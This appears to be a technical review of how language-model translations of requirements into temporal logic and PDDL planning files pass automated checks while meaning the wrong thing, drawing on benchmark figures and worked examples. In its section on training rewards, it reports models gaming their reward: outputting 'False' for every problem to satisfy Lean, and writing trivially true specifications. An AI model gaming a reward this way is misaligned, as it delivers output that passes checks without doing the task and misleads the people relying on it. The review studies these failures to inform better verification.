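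Greenman and colleagues asked people to translate short English sentences, mostly about a panel with three coloured lights, into LTL formulas. Students who had just studied the logic got 47% wrong. A later group of 11 students, who answered questions about a locomotive and explained their reasoning aloud, also got 47% wrong. Among researchers, 28% of 58 answers were wrong.

In the larger student group, 18 of the answers counted as errors matched a different but sensible reading of the English, and without them the error rate would be about 41%. These figures aren't directly comparable to GPT-4o's 56% on the spacecraft requirements, which are much longer. But even with simple sentences, people made errors at a rate that would be alarming in flight software.

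The most common mistake was leaving out "always", so that a rule meant for the whole run applied only to its first moment. Every question had at least one answer with this mistake. Req2LTL partly guards against this by starting the tree with "always" when the sentence names no scope, but the model can still omit an "always" deeper in the formula.

Even one of the researchers misused "eventually" (F). For "The Red light is on in exactly one state", they wrote F(red ∧ X G ¬red), which requires the light to be on at some moment and off at every later one. But the light can flash any number of times before that moment. The delivery robot's F(freezer ∧ F lab) has the same flaw.

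Greenman and colleagues mistakenly describe one common student answer, (G red) U ¬red, as impossible to satisfy. Any run that starts with the light off satisfies it, because "until" is fulfilled at once and there is no earlier moment at which G red must hold. The formula is equivalent to ¬red, so a test for contradictions would not catch this answer.

When people explained a formula in English instead, the two student groups got only 23% and 24% wrong and the researchers 15%. Reviewing a model's formula involves this easier task, but at these rates even an experienced reader would misread about one short formula in seven.

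## What a logic checker catches in translated formulas, and what it lets through

Unlike a human reviewer, a program like Spot never misreads a formula. In *NeuroNL2LTL*, Quansah and Bonnah (2026) built a translation system that uses Spot to check each formula before releasing it. They also used Spot's results as a reward when training the translator. In their tests, 86.2% of the outputs passed every check, but only 27.8% had the same meaning as the reference formula.

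### How the parts fit together

The translator is Flan-T5-XL, a fairly small language model with 3 billion parameters. Quansah and Bonnah trained it further on technical documents and then on about 180,000 requirements with their translations. The model receives a requirement, the name of the requirement's field (such as aerospace) and a definition of each atomic proposition. In a requirement for a car, p might stand for "lane departure detected".

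The model writes in an intermediate language that has a fixed English phrase for each logical symbol, and an ordinary program translates its output into LTL. If the requirement is that every request must eventually be granted, the correct output is "always, if request, then eventually, granted", which the program turns into G(request → F granted). Quansah and Bonnah converted 15 million formulas into the intermediate language and back, and Spot confirmed that all of them kept their meaning.

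The published conversion rules don't include parentheses, however. They turn both G(p ∧ q) and (G p) ∧ q into "always, p and q", although the first requires q at every moment and the second requires it only at the start. The working system evidently does use parentheses, because a repair step adds and removes them. The model therefore still has to put them in the right place.

Spot runs two tests on the resulting formula φ. If the automaton for φ accepts no trace, φ is a contradiction. If the automaton for ¬φ accepts no trace, φ is a tautology, so it constrains nothing.

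Outputs that don't parse or that fail either test go to the repair step. It first tries simple edits, such as adding a parenthesis, inserting a missing operator or changing "eventual" to "eventually". If these fail, a small neural network edits the formula's tree. The repaired output goes through the parser and Spot again, and if it still fails, the user gets no formula.

### About one passing formula in three is right

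Quansah and Bonnah tested the system on about 22,000 requirements from thirteen fields. Every correct formula passes the checks, provided that the reference formulas are neither contradictions nor tautologies. The chance that a passing formula is right is therefore

27.8 / 86.2 ≈ 0.32

General-purpose models from 2024 did worse on the same test. With five examples in the prompt, GPT-4o matched the reference formula 14.7% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 15.4%. GPT-4o matched 43.8% on the spacecraft requirements without examples, so this test is either harder or has less reliable reference formulas. Spot also checked the references, but it can't detect a reference that doesn't match its sentence.

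Another experiment shows that the pass rate depends little on meaning. Quansah and Bonnah removed the definitions of the propositions from the input. Accuracy fell from 27.8% to 19.3% because the model had to guess what each proposition stood for, but the share of outputs that passed every check fell by only about two percentage points.

Quansah and Bonnah also sorted the wrong outputs by whether a check caught them:

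| Kind of error | Share of wrong outputs | Caught by |
|---|---|---|
| Does not parse | 8.7% | Parser |
| Contradiction | 12.3% | Spot |
| Tautology | 7.4% | Spot |
| Passes every check but has the wrong meaning | 71.6% | Nothing |

These shares don't quite fit the other results. Wrong outputs are 72.2% of the total, so undetected errors should be 0.716 × 72.2 = 51.7% of all outputs. But if 86.2% of outputs pass and 27.8% are right, the figure is 86.2 − 27.8 = 58.4%. Most of the difference comes from contradictions, which are 8.9% of all outputs in the table but about 3% according to the published pass rates. The checks therefore miss either 72% or 81% of the errors, and a passing formula is right either 35% or 32% of the time.

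### What the undetected errors look like

Quansah and Bonnah classified 100 of the undetected errors by hand. Of these, 41 were scope errors, where an operator applies to the wrong part of the formula. Another 28 were mix-ups between similar operators, and 17 involved wrong, missing or invented propositions. Nine were grounding failures, and five were of other kinds.

Their example of a scope error is (p U q) → r in place of p U (q → r). To see the difference, suppose p means that a pump is running, q that a tank is full and r that a valve is open. The pump fills the tank, and the valve opens once the tank is full:

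| Moment | Pump running (p) | Tank full (q) | Valve open (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No |
| 2 and after | No | Yes | Yes |

This run violates (p U q) → r. The pump runs until the tank is full, so r must be true, and it must be true at moment 1 because no temporal operator applies to it. But the valve is still closed then. The run satisfies p U (q → r) because the tank isn't full at moment 1, so q → r is already true and the "until" is fulfilled at once.

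The mistranslation, (p U q) → r, is too strong. A run violates p U (q → r) only if the tank is full and the valve is closed at moment 1, and any such run also violates the mistranslation. A controller built for the mistranslation might open the valve at the start or switch the pump off before the tank is full. Spot would pass both formulas.

Most of the operator errors replace "until" (U) with "weak until" (W) or "release" (R). Suppose an old server must stay on until a new one is running, written old U new. The formula old W new is too weak, because it allows the new server never to start. The formula old R new is too strong, because it requires the new server to run from the first moment up to and including the moment when the old one is first on, or forever if the old one is never on.

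A simple program could catch the invented propositions by comparing the names in a formula with the list of definitions. Spot doesn't have this list and accepts any name. But this comparison won't catch the error if the model picks the wrong name from the list.

### Why the formula alone is not enough

Suppose two people use the delivery robot. One wants it to visit the freezer and the lab in any order, and the other wants it to visit the freezer first. The translator gives both of them F freezer ∧ F lab, which is right for the first person and wrong for the second. A check that reads only the formula has to return the same verdict both times. If it accepts the formula, it misses an error, and if it rejects the formula, it blocks a correct translation. No such check can avoid this, however powerful, because its input doesn't include what the person meant.

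Such a check can therefore safely reject only the very few formulas that nobody would want. Two propositions at a single moment allow 16 conditions, and Spot's tests reject only the one that is always true and the one that is always false. Three propositions allow 256, and the tests still reject only those two. Once formulas can describe sequences of moments, there are infinitely many possible meanings.

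Even a contradiction can be a correct translation, as with the Lang2LTL command to go to a classroom and never visit it.

It would help if the check could also read the sentence, but some sentences have more than one meaning. Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026), in *LTLGUARD*, which presents a translation system for small language models, discuss the requirement "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually." This could apply when both a and b are false, or whenever at least one of them is:

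- G((¬a ∧ ¬b) → F c)
- G(¬(a ∧ b) → F c)

The benchmark's reference formula is G(¬(a ∧ b) → F c). The system produced this formula when the prompt included a nearly identical example, and the other formula when the researchers removed that example. Both pass every logical check, and only the person who wrote the requirement knows which is right.

The system matched the reference for 50.0% of the requirements on the benchmark this sentence comes from, with the overlapping examples removed. The figure was 63.9% when the researchers also accepted other reasonable readings.

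Information about intent has to come from outside the formula, and a verdict of right or wrong provides little of it. Ye and Yin compared two kinds of feedback in their system, using a language model to simulate the user. Qwen3.8-Max translated 88.6% of requirements correctly on its first attempt. Accuracy rose to 89.9% when the simulated user said only that a formula was wrong and asked for another, and to 99.5% when it explained what was wrong.

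### Repairs that hide errors

Quansah and Bonnah's repair step first looks for a simple edit that makes the output parse. Suppose the model writes "(p until q and r" without the closing parenthesis, which could go after q or after r. The formula (p U q) ∧ r requires r at the first moment, while p U (q ∧ r) requires r at the same moment as q. Both formulas parse, so the repair can easily turn a syntax error into a scope error.

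In Quansah and Bonnah's tests, 10.5% of outputs needed repair, and the repair step recovered 87.3% of them. Only 18.4% of the repaired formulas were right, compared with 29.1% of those that needed no repair. Quansah and Bonnah suggest that the outputs needing repair came from harder requirements.

The repair step raises overall accuracy from 24.1% to 27.8%. But about four in five repaired formulas are wrong, and the checks that flagged them before the repair no longer do. The system could at least mark repaired formulas so that reviewers know to check them first.

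Andresel and colleagues' results show a similar effect with a weak model. They tested Mistral-7B on 70 requirements, first on its own and then with their full system, which restricts the model to valid syntax, adds similar examples to the prompt and returns the parser's error messages. Converting their percentages into counts gives:

| Setup | Right | Valid but wrong | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
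| Mistral-7B alone | 5 | 2 | 63 |
| Mistral-7B with the full system | 27 | 38 | 5 |

The full system produces more than five times as many correct formulas as the model alone. But the parser catches nearly all of the errors the model makes alone, and only 5 of the 43 that remain in the full system.

Some of these errors are debatable. For "The system shall eventually reach a safe state", the reference formula is GF safe, which requires the system to keep returning to a safe state. The model wrote F safe, which most people would probably consider correct.

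### The checks as a training reward

Quansah and Bonnah also used the checks to train their translator. The reward for an output is

R = α · (1 if it parses) + β · (1 if it passes Spot's tests) − γ · (repair cost)

where α, β and γ are weights and the repair cost is the number of edits. The reward doesn't depend on the reference formula or on the meaning of the sentence. For each requirement, the training method samples several outputs and makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

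Accuracy was 27.8% with this training and 18.2% without it, which is surprising for a reward that ignores meaning. Part of the explanation is that the model had already learned from 180,000 correct translations, so it was likely to produce correct formulas for some requirements. When training makes the broken outputs less likely, the other outputs become more likely, including the correct ones.

This effect alone probably doesn't account for the whole gain. By the published rates, about 73% of outputs passed every check without this training, and 18.2% of all outputs were right, so about 25% of the passing formulas were right (18.2 / 73). With the training, about 86% passed. If the passing formulas had been no better than before, accuracy would have risen only to about 21.5% (0.25 × 86), so they must have improved too. Perhaps broken outputs and subtly wrong ones often have the same cause,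 such as mishandled nesting, and training against one also reduces the other. Chance differences between training runs may also have contributed.

The training can't improve accuracy indefinitely. Once every sampled output for a requirement parses, passes Spot's tests and needs no repair, they all earn the same reward. None is above average, so the model learns nothing more from them, even if they are all wrong. A model could also earn the full reward by translating every requirement as "eventually, p".

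Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *FormaRL*, trained models to translate mathematical problems into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Normally an output earned a reward only if Lean accepted its syntax and a language model judged that it matched the original problem. When they removed the second check, the model soon learned to output the same irrelevant statement, "False", for every problem. Lean accepted 100% of these outputs, although none matched the original problem.

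Quansah and Bonnah's translator didn't collapse in this way, probably because it had already learned from correct translations and most of its outputs were earning the full reward at the start. Huang and colleagues' model had no such preparation, and they had left out the usual penalty for moving too far from the starting model. With both checks in place, their method still raised one model's accuracy on undergraduate mathematics from 4.04% to 26.15%.

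Program verification has a related problem. *Re:Form* (2025) reports that a model rewarded for specifications that a verifier could prove learned to write weak ones that were trivially true of the program. *SpecRL* (2026) gives no reward for empty specifications such as "ensures true", which could otherwise score higher than a meaningful attempt that fails verification. In Quansah and Bonnah's reward, Spot's tautology test similarly rules out formulas that require nothing, but it doesn't catch formulas that require too little.

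A reward can also take the sentence and the reference formula into account. Fang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *RESTL*, trained a translator for signal temporal logic on four such measures:

- how many of the reference formula's propositions the output contains
- how similar the output is to the original sentence when turned back into English
- how close its length is to that of the reference formula
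- how much of its text matches the reference formula

Formula accuracy, which measures how exactly the output matches the reference token by token, rose from 49.6% to 68.4% on one dataset and from 28.5% to 59.9% on another. In samples of 100 formulas, the number of operator errors fell from 39 to 15. Some of these errors were bound to remain because the rewards measure resemblance to the reference, and a formula with F in place of G still closely resembles it.

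### Checking requirements against one another

A formula that passes Spot's tests may still conflict with other requirements for the same system. Andresel and colleagues' system checks for such conflicts using a program called BLACK, which tests whether any trace satisfies all the formulas at once. If none does, BLACK returns an unsatisfiable core, a smaller set of formulas that conflict on their own.

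They tried this on three requirements that contradict each other:

| Requirement | Correct formula |
|---|---|
| Every request must be granted | G(request → F granted) |
| Requests will not be granted | G ¬granted |
| Some request will be made | F request |

Any two of these formulas can hold together, but all three cannot, and BLACK reported the conflict. The researchers then reworded the second requirement as "no request shall be granted", and the model translated it as G ¬request, which means that nobody ever makes a request. This formula passes Spot's tests on its own, but it directly conflicts with F request.

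In English, "no request shall be granted" and "some request will be made" don't conflict, so an engineer who saw these two in the core would suspect a mistranslation. The engineer couldn't detect it from the overall verdict, because the three requirements are inconsistent with or without the mistranslation.

The check catches this error only because someone wrote down the requirement that a request will be made. Without it, G ¬request is consistent with G(request → F granted), which holds vacuously when no request is ever made. Engineers may well leave that requirement out because it seems obvious.

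*Analysing Sanity of Requirements for Avionics Systems (Preliminary Version)* (Barnat, Bauch and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to add it automatically. For a rule about responding to requests, the method also requires that at least one run of the system contain a request. The paper also describes a test for redundancy, which occurs when the other requirements already guarantee a formula. This test would flag G(request → F granted) here, because the formula can't be violated if nobody makes a request. Neither check needs a model of the system, unlike the usual tests for a vacuous pass.

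Other rewordings produced a different error. For "requests are never granted", one version of Andresel and colleagues' system translated each requirement correctly but joined the three formulas with "or" instead of "and". Any trace that satisfied one formula then satisfied the combined formula, so the contradiction disappeared. Using an ordinary program to join the formulas could avoid this error.

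A more basic limitation is that consistency checks can't expose a formula that is merely too weak. If the intended requirements are consistent, some trace satisfies them all, and it will still satisfy the whole set after a too-weak translation replaces one of the formulas, so no conflict can arise. The translation F freezer ∧ F lab would therefore pass alongside any set of requirements compatible with the intended formula. If the intended requirements do conflict, a too-weak translation may hide the conflict.

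Errors that allow forbidden behaviour are common. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* reports 23 cases in which a formula could be true even though the requirement was violated. Consistency checks can catch such a formula only if it also forbids something that the requirement allows.

Andresel and colleagues' system also sends conflicts back to the language model to resolve. This helps if a mistranslation caused the conflict. But if the requirements themselves conflict, as the original three do, the model can make the formulas consistent only by changing the meaning of at least one requirement. The new set would then pass the check, and the engineer might never learn of the original conflict.

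## Checking by agreement: repeated translations and reviews of the plan

A logic tool that checks only the formula can't detect whether it fits the sentence. Another kind of check interprets the same sentence a second time and compares the results. Zuzuárregui and Carpin of the University of California, Merced, describe such a check for farm robots in *As You Wish*, presented at the robotics conference ICRA in 2026. Their earlier mission planner used a language model to turn a request into a plan, and in their tests it occasionally produced and carried out missions that didn't match what the user wanted.

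### A plan and a formula from the same request

The new system gives the request to two copies of Claude Sonnet 4. One copy writes the mission plan, and the other writes an LTL formula that the plan should satisfy. Neither copy is given the other's output. The outputs only have to match in the number of tasks in the mission, because Zuzuárregui and Carpin found that sharing even trivial details biased the results.

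The system checks the formula before the plan. Spot generates a few sample runs that satisfy the formula, and GPT-5 judges whether they fit the original request. A person could do this instead, but the experiments used GPT-5, which comes from a different company than Claude and so may have different biases. If GPT-5 rejects the runs, Claude writes a new formula. If it accepts them, the model checker SPIN tests whether the plan satisfies the formula. When SPIN finds a violation, the system treats the plan as the error, and Claude writes a new one. The system allows ten retries per mission.

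One request, "take 2 CO2 readings of two trees next to each other", could mean one reading at each tree, two at each, or two taken between the trees. GPT-5 rejected the runs of the first formula, and Claude then corrected its interpretation.

Zuzuárregui and Carpin ran 14 missions five times each. An attempt counted as a success if the three models agreed, SPIN verified the plan and the mission matched the user's intent. A conflict meant that GPT-5 rejected the sample runs or SPIN found a violation.

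| Missions | Successful attempts | Conflicts | Conflicts resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 with explicit wording | 24 of 25 | 6 | 5 |
| 5 with vaguer wording | 19 of 25 | 10 | 5 |
| 4 from farmers | 20 of 20 | 0 | 0 |

The overall success rate was 90%, but it is hard to say how much the check contributed because the experiment didn't test the planner alone on the same missions. Ten conflicts were resolved, so the check rescued at most ten missions. The number could be lower, since in some of those conflicts the plan may have been right and only the formula wrong.

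The results also don't separate the missions that the system gave up on from those that passed every check but were wrong. One vaguely worded mission failed in three of five attempts but caused only two conflicts. So in at least one attempt, either the two copies never agreed on the number of tasks, or the system approved a mission that the user hadn't asked for.

### When both copies misread the request

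Suppose the delivery robot used this system and both copies of Claude missed the word "before". The plan goes to the lab first because it is nearer, the formula is F freezer ∧ F lab, and SPIN confirms that the two match. Only GPT-5 could still catch the error, and it checks just a few sample runs. It may do so if one of those runs enters the lab first, but if they all happen to visit the freezer first, they fit the request and the formula passes.

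Sample runs can't expose a formula that is too strong, because the person would accept every run that satisfies it. SPIN might then reject a correct plan, and the system would prompt Claude to change the plan to satisfy the formula.

One of the farmers' missions is a likely case of shared misreading. The farmer asked the robot to plant 300 feet of seeds in a row, a rough guess at the length of the field. The field measures about 285 by 275 feet, so the robot would have had to leave it to finish the row. The models had these measurements. Zuzuárregui and Carpin report the problem as a limitation and suggest checking rules that apply to every mission.

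This appears to be the planting mission listed in the results with five successes and no conflicts. If so, the two copies of Claude and GPT-5 agreed every time on a mission that could have driven a farm vehicle out of its field. The farmer presumably wanted a full row, but all three models took the number literally. Comparing their answers couldn't reveal the mistake because it was already in the request.

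### Voting among translations

*SELP*, by Wu, Xiong and colleagues, compares many more translations of each command. The system plans tasks for drones and robot arms. A language model first rewords the command in 20 ways, and a fine-tuned translator writes ten formulas for each version. The Spot software then groups the 200 formulas by meaning, and the system uses one from the largest group.

Wu and colleagues argue that a translator with over 50% accuracy can give high confidence through majority voting. That would be true if the votes were independent. The last column of this table shows the error rate that a majority of just five independent votes would have, if each were as accurate as the translator without voting:

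| Test set | Correct without voting | Correct with voting | Errors with voting | Errors with five independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone navigation | 88.4% | 98.0% | 2.0% | 1.3% |
| Robot arm | 87.4% | 95.2% | 4.8% | 1.6% |
| Cleanup World | 91.0% | 96.0% | 4.0% | 0.6% |
| OSM | 92.7% | 96.6% | 3.4% | 0.3% |

For drone navigation, the chance that at least three of five independent votes are wrong is

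10 × 0.884² × 0.116³ + 5 × 0.884 × 0.116⁴ + 0.116⁵ ≈ 0.013

Voting removed more than half of the errors on every test set. But a majority of 200 independent votes would almost never be wrong, and the 200 real votes did worse than even five independent votes would have.

The likely reason is that some commands are much harder than others. Suppose a translator is right 90% of the time on nine commands out of ten, but only 20% of the time on the tenth, where it usually writes the same wrong formula. Its average accuracy is 83%. Voting raises this to about 90%, because the translator now gets the nine easier commands right almost every time, but its accuracy on the tenth falls from 20% to almost zero. The 50% threshold therefore has to hold for each command separately, and a good average doesn't guarantee that.

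Rewording the command gives the translator several chances to interpret it correctly. But if the rewording model misinterprets the command, all 20 versions may contain the same mistake.

Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025) use repeated sampling in *ConformalNL2LTL* to decide when to consult a second model or a person. They prove that the share of instructions translated correctly will be at least a level the user chooses, such as 95%. The proof assumes that new instructions come from the same distribution as a set of examples with known correct formulas, and that the person always picks the right option when the system offers it.

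### Comparing the finished plan with the instruction

A model can also review the plan that results from a formula. In *AutoTAMP* (Chen, Arkin and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 translated instructions into signal temporal logic, and a planner computed a route from the resulting formula. GPT-4 then received the instruction, the formula and a timed list of the places on the route. If it judged that the route didn't fit the instruction, it changed the formula and the planner computed a new route, for up to three rounds.

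In a simulated house, this review raised the success rate from 59.5% with syntax correction alone to 82.5%. The gain ranged from 5 to 23 percentage points across six kinds of task. Separate programs checked the routes against the tasks, so these figures don't depend on the translated formulas.

GPT-4 was both translator and reviewer, so it evidently detected in the route some errors that it had made in the formula. A list of places is easier to compare with a sentence than a formula is. For the delivery robot, the list would show the lab at step 2 and the freezer at step 7, which clearly contradicts "before". On the map where the freezer is nearer, however, the same wrong formula produces a correct route, so the review would miss the error. This does no harm if the robot follows the route once and the system discards the formula, but the error remains if the system keeps the formula for later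 jobs.

### Translating the formula back for approval

Ye and Yin show the user an English version of the formula, as in the example of the projector blind. The model that writes the English version is given only the formula, so it can't use the original request to fill in anything the formula leaves out. The user then accepts the formula or explains what is wrong with it, and this can repeat for up to ten rounds.

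For a test on 500 requirements, published in September 2026, three language models took the user's place and decided by majority vote:

| Translator | Correct on first attempt | Accepted within ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6.8% | 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.6% | 48.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.2% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 86.4% | 98.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Flash | 81.4% | 99.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 89.0% | 99.2% |
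| Qwen3.8-Max | 88.6% | 99.2% |

The paper calls the last column accuracy, but the column counts the formulas that the three models accepted. Experts reviewed 634 accepted formulas and confirmed 629 of them (99.2%), so most of the gain seems real.

The loop depends on judges that rarely accept wrong formulas. In another experiment, Ye and Yin made the judges accept wrong formulas 10% of the time. The loop then accepted a formula from Qwen2.5-7B for 92.0% of requirements, but the share that was correct fell from 76.0% to 62.5%. A weak translator produces many wrong formulas, and each one is another chance for a false acceptance.

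People also tested the system on 40 requirements with each of the seven translators. They accepted a formula in 202 of the 280 sessions, including 154 of the 160 with the four strongest translators. The study doesn't report how many of these formulas were correct.

The English version can be wrong. In one case the formula correctly represented solar generation as greater than household demand, but the English version read "not equal to" in all ten rounds, so the judges never accepted the formula. Rejecting a correct formula wastes time but is otherwise harmless.

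Accepting a wrong formula is more serious, and this may have happened in two of the six accepted examples that the paper prints. One requirement says that a car's hazard lights must start flashing within half a second whenever the driver presses the hazard switch or the car places an emergency call. The accepted formula, with F limited to the next half second, is

(switch → F flash) ∧ (call → F flash)

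The rule about the light switch has no "always", so it applies only at the first moment. If the driver presses the switch a minute later, the lights may stay off. The English version stated that both rules must hold, which sounds right.

The other example is a drone that must reach an altitude band within 40 seconds and stay there for five minutes. Leaving out the time limits, the accepted formula is

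¬band U (band ∧ G band)

Ye and Yin define "until" so that the left side must still hold when the right side becomes true. The drone would have to be inside and outside the band at once, so no flight can satisfy the formula. A satisfiability check would have rejected it. But the judges compared only English sentences, and "outside the band until it is inside" makes sense in English.

The paper may have simplified these formulas for print, and the expert review suggests that such cases are rare. Still, if a right and a wrong formula produce the same English sentence, adding judges won't help.

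### How often unanimous translations are wrong

*SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agreement is a sign of correctness. GPT-5.2 translated each sentence into signal temporal logic five times. When the five formulas differed in meaning, the translation was wrong in 77.8% of cases. When all five had the same meaning, it was still wrong in 37.5%.

GPT-5.2 got nearly half of the sentences wrong overall. Together, these figures imply that its five answers agreed for about three in four sentences, including about three fifths of the ones it got wrong. A system that flagged only disagreements would therefore miss most of the errors.

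The study also compared ways of scoring how suspicious a translation looks. Each method was judged by how often it scored a wrong translation as more suspicious than a right one, where guessing would give 50%. Translating the formula back into English and having a model compare the two sentences achieved 63%, and repeated translation achieved 66%. Averaging three kinds of review by the same model also gave 66%, a small gain that Wang and colleagues attribute to correlated errors. Combining back-translation with repeated translation gave 71%, because the two methods miss different errors. For a different translator and a logic of spatial relations, the combination reached 92%.

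Ye and Yin report much better results for back-translation, with judges who agreed with experts in 398 of 400 cases. The choice of sentences probably explains part of the difference. The benchmark that Wang and colleagues used gives conflicting reference formulas for 114 sentences, so a check based only on the sentence and the formula cannot get them all right. Experts wrote and cross-checked Ye and Yin's requirements and marked those that lacked information.

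### Requirements that several models misread

Using models from different companies might make errors more independent. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, published in August 2026, allows a small test of this, because six models each translated the same 15 requirements five times. It also reports a self-consistency score, which is the share of pairs among a model's five formulas that are identical apart from parentheses and the names of propositions:

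| Model | Correct attempts | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 83% | 0.37 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 81% | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73% | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super 49B | 69% | 0.50 |
| GPT-5 mini | 63% | 0.43 |

The two columns are almost unrelated. GPT-5.2 was the most accurate model and the least consistent, partly because it expressed the same meaning with different formulas. The consistency score counts these formulas as disagreeing, but a vote that used Spot to group equivalent formulas would count them as agreeing.

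Two requirements account for about 40% of the wrong formulas. In Req 6, the rule on manual override, several models reversed the implication and so left out the ban. In Req 8, the rule on who may talk during a call, many formulas covered only one of the rule's two halves.

The published success rates for one, three and five attempts are enough to work out how the correct answers were distributed:

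| Requirement | Correct attempts out of 30 | Correct attempts by each of the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Req 6 (override) | 5 | 4, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Req 8 (call) | 8 | 5, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0 |

Four models never translated Req 6 correctly, and three never translated Req 8 correctly, so a vote among any one of these models' attempts could not have produced the right formula. A vote across all 30 attempts would probably have failed too, unless the wrong attempts were spread across many different formulas. For each requirement, one model was right at least four times out of five, but the other models would have outvoted it.

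The study also lists the faults in the incorrect formulas, some of which had more than one:

| Fault | Count |
|---|---|
| Part of the requirement is missing | 32 |
| A proposition is badly formulated | 29 |
| The formula can be true when the requirement is violated | 23 |
| An expected temporal operator is missing | 18 |
| A proposition is defined but never used | 12 |
| A proposition is written in the negative | 8 |
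| The formula implies something that the requirement doesn't | 7 |
| An operator is used incorrectly | 6 |
| The syntax is incorrect | 2 |

The 23 formulas that can be true despite a violation are the most worrying for verification, because a system that breaks the requirement could pass model checking. The study doesn't report which requirements they came from, but many were probably from Req 6, since the reversed implication has this effect and 25 of the attempts at that requirement were wrong.

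Req 14, about checking messages for errors and correcting them, shows when agreement helps. The models translated it correctly in only 67% of attempts, but each model was right at least twice out of five, so most of the failures were random slips, such as an operator that a model omits on one attempt and includes on the next. Comparing several attempts exposes such errors, and a vote often corrects them. If the wording leads the models to the same wrong reading, as in Req 6, further attempts mostly add votes for the wrong formula.

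## Planning problems that can be solved but describe the wrong task

In PDDL, the language used to describe tasks to planning software, a problem consists of two files. The domain file lists the possible actions, along with each action's conditions and effects. The problem file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. In most of this research the domain file already exists, and the language model writes only the problem file.

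### One missing goal fact

Suppose three blocks stand on a table and someone tells a robot arm: "Stack the three blocks in one tower, with a at the bottom, b in the middle and c on top." The main parts of a correct problem file are:

```
(:objects a b c)
(:init (on-table a) (on-table b) (on-table c)
       (clear a) (clear b) (clear c) (arm-empty))
(:goal (and (on b a) (on c b)))
```

The fact (on b a) means b rests directly on a, and (clear a) means nothing rests on a. The goal describes only the final state, so in LTL it would be F(on b a ∧ on c b). The shortest plan has four actions: pick up b, stack it on a, pick up c, and stack it on b.

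Now suppose the model leaves out (on b a), so that the goal is only (on c b). The planner returns a two-action plan that picks up c and stacks it on b. The plan is valid and as short as possible, but it leaves a by itself. The person wanted a tower with a under the other two blocks, but the shorter goal also allows a to be beside them, on top of them or in the robot's grip.

Leaving a fact out of the goal isn't always a mistake. The correct goal doesn't mention that a is on the table, that c is clear or that the arm is empty, because these facts must be true once the tower stands. The starting state can also hide the error, as the map did for the delivery robot. If b starts on a, both goals lead to the same two actions, which build the correct tower.

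### Why finding a plan proves so little

A plan shows that the goal in the file can be reached from the starting state in the file. A plan validator such as VAL can confirm this by checking each action in turn, but like the delivery robot's model checker, it tests the plan against the same goal the planner used.

This test is even easier to pass when the goal is too weak. A plan that achieves every fact in a goal also achieves any subset of them, so deleting goal facts never makes a solvable problem unsolvable. But it can make an unsolvable problem solvable, and if all the facts are deleted, the planner succeeds by doing nothing.

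*Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) reports cases in which models produced a PDDL goal even though the objective could not be expressed or achieved in the domain. A planner would probably expose an unachievable goal, but if the model has replaced an inexpressible objective with something simpler, the planner may well find a plan for the replacement.

### Comparing the problem files

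*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that compares the model's problem file with a reference file instead of relying on a planner. The benchmark has 145,918 pairs of English descriptions and problem files from three standard planning domains: Blocks World, Gripper (a robot carries balls between rooms) and Floor Tile (robots paint tiles).

Many different files can describe the same task, so the algorithm can't compare them literally. It first turns each file into a graph, with a node for every object and every fact. The node for (on c b) has one edge to c and one to b, labelled by position to preserve the order of the two blocks. The algorithm then adds to each goal every fact that holds in all reachable goal states. Finally, it looks for a pairing of the two files' objects that makes the graphs match.

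In the three-block example, completing the correct goal adds (on-table a), (clear c) and (arm-empty), for five facts in all. The faulty goal (on c b) gains nothing, because no other fact holds in all four of its final arrangements. The graphs therefore differ, and the algorithm marks the file as wrong.

The algorithm ignores the objects' names, which can make it too lenient. All three blocks start on the table with nothing on them, so swapping the names a and c leaves the starting state unchanged. By the published definition, a file whose goal is the tower upside down, with a on top, would count as equivalent to the correct one.

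Of GPT-4o's problem files, 96.1% parsed and 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% were correct. Nearly three quarters of the solvable files therefore described a different task from the reference. Gemma 2 27B, a small open model, produced the highest share of correct files, 34.2%, after further training on the benchmark's examples.

Some of these errors were not misreadings of the task. Models often gave the objects types, as other versions of these domains do, although the domain files in the prompt had none. Scores rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored the types. A program can detect this error by comparing the problem file with the domain file, although the benchmark's parser accepted it.

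*An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in Off-the-Shelf LLMs* (Vyas, Graux et al., 2025) tested 20 models on 13,203 of the benchmark's problems and found a similar gap. The best model, LLaMA-3.1-405B, wrote an equivalent file about 32% of the time. GPT-4o-mini's files parsed most often but were among the least often equivalent.

### When the English is wrong

*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues, October 2026) reported that half of the benchmark's Floor Tile descriptions did not match their reference files. The team had sampled 300 problems, 100 from each domain, and noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.6 did far worse on Floor Tile than on the other two. It got 40 of the 42 problems that summarized the grid right, but none of the 58 that described the grid sentence by sentence. The other three models also got none of those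 58 right.

The 58 descriptions had two faults. Where the text should have given a robot's position, it gave the robot's name, as in "The robot is at tile robot1." It also reversed the positions of neighbouring tiles. In the smallest example, the reference file puts tile 2 to the right of tile 1, but the English reverses them. The models followed the text, copying the meaningless positions and building the mirror-image grid.

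The benchmark contains 3,086 such problems, half of its 6,172 Floor Tile problems. When Vaccarino and colleagues corrected both faults in the 58 descriptions, Sonnet 4.6 got 49 right and Claude Haiku 4.5 got 52. Correcting only one fault recovered at most six.

The faults went unnoticed because one program generated the English from templates and another scored the answers, so nobody had to read the text. Zuo and colleagues had suggested that Floor Tile was difficult for models because it is less common than the other domains.

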